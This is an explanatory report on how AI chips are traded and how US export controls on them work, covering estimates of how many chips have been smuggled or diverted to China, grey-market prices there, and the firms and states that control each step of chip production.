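# International agreements on the distribution of AI chips and their enforcement against diversion

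## AI chips, export controls and diversion

In an international agreement on the distribution of AI chips, the states that make the chips jointly decide who may buy them, how many and on what conditions, and act together when someone resells them to a barred buyer. As of December 2026, no multilateral treaty does this. The existing measures are United States export rules that also bind companies abroad, some bilateral deals between the United States and other governments, and a loosely worded declaration on supply chains that ten states signed in November 2026. The American rules mainly target China. Much of the dispute about them concerns diversion, the transfer of a chip to a buyer, place or use forbidden by the rules governing its sale.

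### Counting computing power

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Both tasks require vast numbers of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of AI chips, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). A laboratory with fifty H100s can do useful research but cannot train a leading model, so regulators care about the quantity of chips as well as the type.

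The American rules score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). To get the score, one takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the bit length of those operations, that is, by the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) score of 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer cannot change the score by quoting the speed at a lower precision. A data centre's TPP is the sum of its chips' scores. The newest American rule uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS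 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents, dividing the total computing power of a stock of chips by that of one H100. This makes different generations and brands comparable but loses some precision. Nvidia's later H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 but larger and faster memory, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model can answer users' requests more than arithmetic speed does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has dealt with this by measuring memory separately. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two ceilings for chips that may go to China on easier terms, a TPP of 21,000 (about 1.3 H100s) and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

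### From a design to a rented server

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia and AMD, own no chip factory. They send their design files to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that very few firms can build. Other firms make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging company, sometimes the foundry itself, joins processor and memory into one module and tests it. Server makers mount several modules in a machine with power, cooling and network links. Data-centre operators then install hundreds or thousands of these servers and either use them or rent out their capacity over a network.

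A government can intervene at any of these steps, and the United States has done so at most of them. It restricted high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set rules for foundries and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry knows who ordered a chip and can examine what it is producing, but it may not know who the customer is acting for or where the finished product will go. BIS therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved company attests otherwise.

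The early steps of the supply chain involve few companies. The later ones involve many resellers, freight forwarders and data centres, and the designer loses track of its chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Nvidia's defenders argue the company cannot keep track of everything it has sold. At this stage the chips are usually sold in whole servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, once remarked that the company's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a backpack. That is true, but such a system can be diverted as ordinary freight.

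### How an export control works

According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), BIS added two entries to the Commerce Control List, its list of export-controlled items, in October 2022: 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Listed items can still be sold, but the seller needs a licence for certain destinations. BIS publishes in advance whether it will review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban.

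BIS considers the end user (who will have the chip) and the end use (what it is for) as well as the destination. A seller needs a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if that company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese firm cannot legally avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Malaysia. The same rule applies to companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence. Sellers must therefore carry out know-your-customer checks to establish who a customer is and who owns it.

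American export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. Re-export, the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, can require its own licence, as can a transfer between two owners in the same country. Under the policy of January 2026, BIS reviews applications to send H200s from the United States to a user in China case by case, but it presumes denial when a trader in a third country applies to ship the same chips to the same user.

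Foreign factories make most AI chips, and many of those chips never pass through the United States. The United States claims jurisdiction over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Advanced foundries everywhere use some American technology or equipment, so a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Singapore can fall under American law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a controlled chip stays controlled after it is built into a foreign-made server. BIS has also applied the rule to China's own products. In May 2025 guidance, summarised by Mondaq, it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American regulations because the chips' makers had probably relied on American technology without a licence.

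The United States can claim jurisdiction over a crate of chips in a foreign port much more easily than it can inspect it, because the customs officers and prosecutors there work for another government, which may have no equivalent law. A foreign company that ignores BIS risks losing its American suppliers, which is a strong sanction against TSMC but a weak one against a newly created trading firm. Mondaq's legal analysis *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) predicted that the controls' long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones.

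### The American rules since 2022

The first controls on AI chips and the machines that make them date from 7 October 2022. Their stated aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023). In October 2023 BIS tightened the performance thresholds and widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop purchases through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required licences worldwide and set national allocations. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule was never enforced. In January 2026 BIS moved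 applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The latest step is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment on it. In force since 19 November 2026, it formally repealed the 2025 framework, extended the controls to rented computing power, and introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

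### Four routes to computing power

Chinese companies have obtained American computing power in four ways that are easily confused. Only one of them is smuggling.

In smuggling, hardware physically reaches a buyer barred by the rules, generally because someone has misstated the destination or the customer. Reuters describes servers passing through third countries and intermediary companies. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China.

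A buyer can get much the same computing power legally through a gap in the rules as through diversion. The 2022 threshold depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could lower that speed, keep most of the arithmetic power, and legally sell the modified chips to China. BIS closed the gap a year later by replacing the criterion with performance density, which relates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) to its area. The rules' geographic limits left a wider gap, because until November 2026 a company in Singapore with no Chinese parent could buy the most advanced chips without a licence. Regulators can close such gaps only by rewriting the rules, since more investigators cannot stop sales that are legal.

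Remote access lets customers use chips over a network without moving them. For years BIS held that it had no power to regulate this. Its published advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, and so exports nothing. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The November 2026 rule restricted this for large volumes by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any data centre that they know will give companies from China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) interprets this as BIS treating renting as a form of diversion. BIS's legal authority for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the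 bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it.

AI chips can also reach Chinese companies through licensed sales, which the term "smuggling" leaves out because the American government approves them. Reuters reported that, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Fewer chips may have arrived, since approval comes before delivery.

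The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell the routes apart. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which would be illegal. At the time, the company needed no licence to buy chips for data centres in Singapore and was broadly permitted to rent them to Chinese customers, so the legality depends on where the servers physically went. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and in late November 2026 the United States put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. An estimate of China's computing power has to include all four routes, but an estimate of how well the rules are enforced should leave out whatever was legal when it happened.

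### What other governments have agreed to

The closest thing to a multilateral agreement is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, signed by the United States, Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the American government's official name for AI since an executive order by President Trump. The declaration's wording, available in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the participants to cooperate on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own policy.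 Five proposed working groups would do the practical work. Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines.

Signing this declaration, which is not a treaty, did not secure favorable treatment under US export rules. Singapore signed on a Sunday, and the next day BIS released a rule that named it among five countries with a heightened risk of diversion. Israel also signed, but Holland & Knight notes that under the same rule Israeli chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status open to designers from many other allied countries.

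A binding agreement would have to end arbitrage, the practice of buying chips where a sale is allowed for use where it is not. Traders can exploit any difference between two suppliers' rules, so a common standard would have to remove the differences that matter and keep them from returning. The agreement would also need the producing states, those whose firms design or make AI chips or supply the memory and machines needed to make them. It is not obvious what would persuade these governments to join and stay, because their companies earn money from the sales the agreement would restrict. The controls are worthwhile only if the delay they impose on a barred buyer outweighs their drawbacks. They reduce sales, take effort to enforce, antagonise trading partners, and give China a reason to build its own chips faster. The length of the delay depends primarily on how many chips reach the buyer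 despite the controls.

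## Measuring how many chips are diverted

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, because smugglers conceal them and American officials can do little inside China. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS may investigate there, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Researchers therefore rely on evidence such as indictments, press investigations, online offers, procurement notices, customs records and prices. Their figures range from a few dozen documented chips to more than a million inferred ones.

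The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI put the chips that China had bought legally or made itself at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, a figure quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. By these estimates, smuggling supplied roughly a third of the computing power inside China, with a range from a fifth to more than half.

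### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI began with twelve cases that prosecutors or journalists had made public, excluding attempts known to have failed. It converted the number of chips in each case into H100-equivalents. The smallest case involved a college student's six A100s, an older model, which count as about two H100s. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about two and a half. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

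Two cases make up almost nine tenths of that sum, and both are uncertain. The larger is the alleged Super Micro scheme, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000 H100-equivalents, based on the $2.5 billion worth of servers that a front company bought. Prosecutors allege that most of those servers went to China, but the only amount they explicitly allege in the indictment is $510 million worth, during a few weeks in spring 2025. The other case is Megaspeed, at 111,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's entry is the difference of 50,000 chips, and nobody has publicly established where they are.

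So the total of nearly 300,000 is a sum of allegations. It may be too high, because courts have not ruled on most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. It may also be far too low, because it includes only detected cases.

### How much smuggling stays hidden

Epoch AI corrects for both errors with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the spread of the results. To discount the known cases, it varies the Super Micro figure between half and all of the $2.5 billion and the Megaspeed figure between zero and 50,000 chips, then subtracts about a fifth more for inaccurate reporting. It then divides the remainder by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered.

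The assumed share of smuggling that has come to light affects the estimate more than any other assumption, as a rough calculation shows. Using the middle of each range reduces the known cases from 282,000 to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, which is Epoch AI's median, the true total is about 610,000. The total is 1.5 million if only a tenth has come to light, and 190,000 if four fifths has. This spread is close to the simulation's whole interval for the estimate based on known cases, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000.

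The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence. Epoch AI bases it on detection rates for other hidden activities, using figures of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these than like drug smuggling, because a trader who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't direct evidence of how much chip smuggling is detected. The range is also inconsistent, at 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote.

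Later cases show that detection can lag by years. On 1 October 2026, American prosecutors announced the arrest of a computer dealer over servers worth more than $300 million, allegedly shipped to China in 2023 and 2024, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Only two cases on Epoch AI's list, then five months old, were larger by value. One arrest cannot establish the detection rate, but it makes the upper part of the 10 to 80% range less plausible.

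### Counting the sellers

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so traders there advertise them, and researchers can also estimate the trade from the buyers' end. Grunewald and Fist did this for 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. They based the number of sellers on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found about 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. Some of the 70 might be fake, and the investigation might have missed others, so they used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

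The estimate depends mostly on sales per seller, whose range spans a factor of almost 60, compared with four for the number of sellers. Seventy-five sellers each moving 130 chips a month, roughly the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would sell about 117,000 chips a year. But sellers in the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected averaged only about 200 chips a *year*, which would give a total of 15,000. They treated that average as the low end because several reports described single orders of 2,000 chips or more, and a few big traders can sell more than dozens of small ones combined. They also gave a one-in-five chance that there is a second channel, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips each and pass on 40% or more.

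Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Two years earlier, they had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if China made a concerted effort. They warn that the newer model probably understates how difficult smuggling is, because they built it around the ways smuggling could succeed. As a cross-check, they searched three Chinese platforms and found 132 offers of controlled chips. Extrapolating from the stock that some sellers claimed to all the offers gave about 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and likely unreliable, and sellers can claim stock that does not exist.

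Epoch AI used this seller model for the second half of its own estimate. It widened the range for the number of sellers in 2025, allowed for much larger traders during the months when the United States blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and added about a fifth for chips that bypass the traders. This gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer, so the two halves should give the same total, and they roughly do. Epoch AI averaged the two totals, giving more weight to the one based on known cases, and got 660,000.

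Averaging also narrowed the interval, but some of that added precision is not real because the two estimates share evidence. Both use five of the twelve known cases, and both rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. The agreement with other researchers is also weaker support than it seems, because Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure to estimate the 2025 volume, and Epoch AI took its seller model from the same CNAS paper. The medians below are from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

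| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The researchers disagree more about which chip models were diverted than about how many chips were. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the diverted chips were Blackwells, while Zakaria assumes a mix with more H100s.

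### Procurement notices and customs records

A September 2026 report by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, includes only chips and shipments named in documents, without extrapolating. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. In Southeast Asian trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

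Chinese procurement records identify buyers, which simulations cannot do. C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists four A100s for a state-owned telecommunications institute, from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Buyers often include the chips in large orders covering many products. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, also examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found A100s and H100s among the goods years after the controls began.

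A procurement notice does not show when a chip entered China, however. China could import A100s legally until October 2022, and Grunewald and Fist point out that buyers may have stockpiled them, so an A100 sold in 2025 may have been imported legally. A notice also may not lead to a purchase. In one of the fact sheet's examples, the university had not yet awarded the tender, which was for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Private companies, which buy most of China's AI chips, do not publish such notices.

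Customs records have different weaknesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some of the chips that C4ADS traced went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where a shipment could plausibly be stopping at a chip-testing plant. Some valuable consignments had no declared weight or freight cost. One Hong Kong company made $8.7 million in trades in a single day in March 2025, so a few entries can dominate a small dataset. Searching for Nvidia products also misses servers that smugglers label as something else. C4ADS therefore considers its findings almost certainly too low. They are best read as proof that these channels exist, since 56 chips in six months can neither confirm nor rule out an estimate of several hundred thousand.

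Other investigators have found individual machines. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava detected 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the company's network but could not tell where they physically were. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* recounts how Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips in Shanghai because a company had pledged it as collateral for a loan and put its serial number in the application. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in the published weights of leading Chinese models, but Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* notes that those chips could have been in a data centre abroad. Fernholz also attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, more than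 four times the median in Epoch's April report.

### Why billing data mislead

Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor measure of diversion because it reflects where customers are billed. Global companies often centralise their billing in a hub and send the goods elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2024, customers in Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, far more than a city-state could plausibly use. But Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Nvidia's own filing also described shipments to Singapore as "insignificant".

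Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the same point in November 2026, saying that the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, which reports his remarks, puts the share used there at 1%. Grunewald and Fist seem to have misread a figure of this kind. They describe 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 as exports to Singapore and take it as a sign that many of the chips were really bound for China, though their estimate does not depend on this figure.

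The gap between 22% and 1% also does not rule out diversion by Singapore's traders, because it covers both chips that went legitimately to data centres in other countries and any that went to China. The accounts do not separate the two, and Singapore's government cannot separate them either. Wong said a week later that his government lacked full information on where the chips end up, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

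Figures for physical imports are better, but they combine diverted chips with chips rented out legally. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He attributes this to Chinese demand that had moved there. Much of that demand may have been legal at the time, since ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply two fifths of China's AI computing power. An estimate by Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, also combines the two. According to Benzinga, Culper attributes more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in Nvidia's 2026 financial year to Chinese demand, through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

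### What Nvidia and its defenders say

Nvidia once told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. By October 2026, it was arguing instead that the scale was small. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

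The first half of that claim is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, and if they have found a quarter of it, 0.5% becomes 2%. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The comparison with China's existing computing power is the weak part of the argument, because a trivial share of Nvidia's sales can still matter a great deal in China, which has far fewer chips.

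The company's defenders say it cannot track every chip, but that concerns blame rather than the number of chips diverted. More relevant to the number is the company's own argument that diverted systems are "a recipe for failure" because it refuses to service them. The estimates are of chips entering China, and some of those may since have broken down with nobody to repair them. The prices buyers pay suggest that they accept this risk.

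### Prices in China

If smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, competition would push prices in China down towards American prices plus the cost of smuggling. A large premium over American prices suggests that the controls are holding supply below demand. In 2024 there was hardly any premium, according to the press reports that Grunewald and Fist reviewed. In July 2025 servers with eight B200s cost about 50% more in China than in the United States, according to Bug's *Milijardu dolara Nvidijinih čipova u Kini i nakon izvoznih kontrola*, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation. The newspaper found that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in three months.

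The premium has since grown much larger. Prices for a server with eight B300s, the next model, appear in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard, and in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays interviews by the *South China Morning Post*, also gives a price.

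| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (under $0.6 million) | $0.5 million | about 1.2 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $0.55 million | about 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $0.4 million | about 2.8 | Thubron |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $0.77–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | Freedom Bunker |

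The ratios are rough because American prices vary with the server maker and the source. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported a markup of five to six times in late November, based on a Chinese price only slightly higher than the one in the last row. American prices also rose over the year, so the controls do not explain the whole increase. Each Chinese price comes from a few anonymous traders who spoke to a journalist.

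The black-market price of AI servers does not by itself show how many chips are diverted, because either scarcity or growing demand can raise it. Reuters' sources attributed the spring increase partly to scarcity after the Super Micro prosecution in March and partly to Chinese technology companies' growing need for computing power. Prices rose for older chips too. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price by June. The new restrictions on renting chips abroad probably added to demand in November, but the B300 server had already reached about 15 million yuan a few months earlier. High prices also increase profits for the remaining smugglers, since each server now sells for roughly $2 million more than it costs in the United States.

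### Estimates that include 2026

Epoch AI's figures stop at December 2025, and it declined to predict what would follow. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China in recent years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware calculated that this would be about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Either amount would exceed the top of Epoch AI's interval. But the calculation counts only the power drawn by the chips themselves, so there are fewer chips if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of the servers. SemiAnalysis says it tracks chip production and destinations, but it has not published the number of chips or how it estimated the power, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

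The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes that 276,000 chips, or 4% of planned American production, will be diverted in 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is almost the same, at 280,000 chips. If that assumption and Epoch AI's estimate are both right, the prosecutions of 2026 have made little difference to the volume. The rise in Chinese prices suggests that they did make a difference, unless growing demand explains most of the rise.

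## Who makes AI chips, and how buyers exploit gaps between suppliers

Only a few companies can carry out each step in making an advanced AI chip, and some steps have only one supplier. A government that controls a step with one supplier can block a sale alone, because nobody can finish the chip without that step. Where several companies do the same work, a customer refused by one can go to another. An agreement therefore needs to include the states whose firms have no substitute and every state whose firms could replace a supplier that refuses to sell.

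### The firms and states at each step

American companies design most AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored ranking, puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the companies it covers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. The four American companies together had about 97% of the total. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips for all four, so its factories produced nearly all of that computing power.

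Most high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean companies. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung's gain came largely from SK Hynix, so the two companies' combined share rose only from 79% to 83%.

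| Step | Main firms | States | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | about 97% of the computing power in Voronoi's ranking |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | nearly all of that 97% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 83% Korean, 18% American (rounded) |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | TSMC is the largest for AI chips |
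| Most advanced lithography | ASML | Netherlands | sole supplier |
| Machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | a few firms for each type of machine |

The states an agreement needs depend on what it is meant to stop. Together, the United States and Taiwan could block most sales of finished chips. They could do much less about chips that China makes itself, because a Chinese foundry needs machines and memory rather than TSMC. To limit those chips, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter more than Taiwan.

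The United States has tried to cover these countries' exports with its own law. In December 2024 it used the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over any foreign chipmaking machine that contains even one American chip, and told exporters to presume that every machine does. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules cover virtually every such machine in the world. But for most types of machine, they restrict sales only to particular Chinese factories, and BIS exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, leaving those to the two countries' own controls.

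### Designers other than Nvidia

The largest challenge to Nvidia comes from its own customers. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its in-house TPUs. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and the American chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Amazon has a similar arrangement for its Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. The Trainium2 has roughly two thirds of the H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia charges more than $20,000 for an H100, so a large cloud company has a strong reason to design its own chips.

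Chips such as TPUs and Trainiums have so far been hard to divert because their designers kept them in their own data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes them as nonexistent in China. Diversion may become easier as more companies take possession of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), which covers its data on chip owners, notes that Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. AMD, like Nvidia, already sells to any buyer the rules allow.

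Smaller designers elsewhere include Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea, Preferred Networks in Japan, Axelera AI in the Netherlands and Hailo in Israel, though Hailo's chips go mostly into cameras, cars and other devices. None of them is among the large sellers in Epoch AI's or Voronoi's figures. They are more firms to check, but they add almost no chokepoints because they order their chips from TSMC or Samsung. A Korean designer that used Samsung for both fabrication and memory would come closest to a supply chain without Taiwan or an American designer, though the foreign direct product rule could still apply to its chips.

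### China's own production

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it produced about 450,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The total computing power of those chips grew faster, from 180,000 to 530,000 H100-equivalents, because Huawei moved from the 910B to the 910C, which is more than twice as fast. The market research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, IDC also counted 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and 116,000 each from Baidu's Kunlunxin and from Cambricon, a listed company in Beijing.

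The 41% in that headline is a share of about four million cards, not of computing power, which varies widely between cards. Epoch AI rates Cambricon's main chip at 0.26 H100-equivalents, so the roughly 110,000 chips the company sold in 2025 had the computing power of fewer than 30,000 H100s. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. At the same rating, those would equal 130,000 H100s, or about four days of Nvidia's shipments at the end of 2025. The true figure would be somewhat higher because some of the chips are meant to be a newer model.

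Fabrication is one limit on Chinese output. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it has to use older machines and expose the finest layers several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a defect, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Relying on older machines also keeps Huawei on 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes. These figures are names for manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and no longer measure any part of the chip. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030, according to Epoch AI.

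Memory is the tighter limit for now. A finished processor is of little use for large models without high-bandwidth memory, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce it. Counterpoint Research gives CXMT 10% of the world market for ordinary memory, up from 4% a year earlier, but does not include it in its ranking for high-bandwidth memory.

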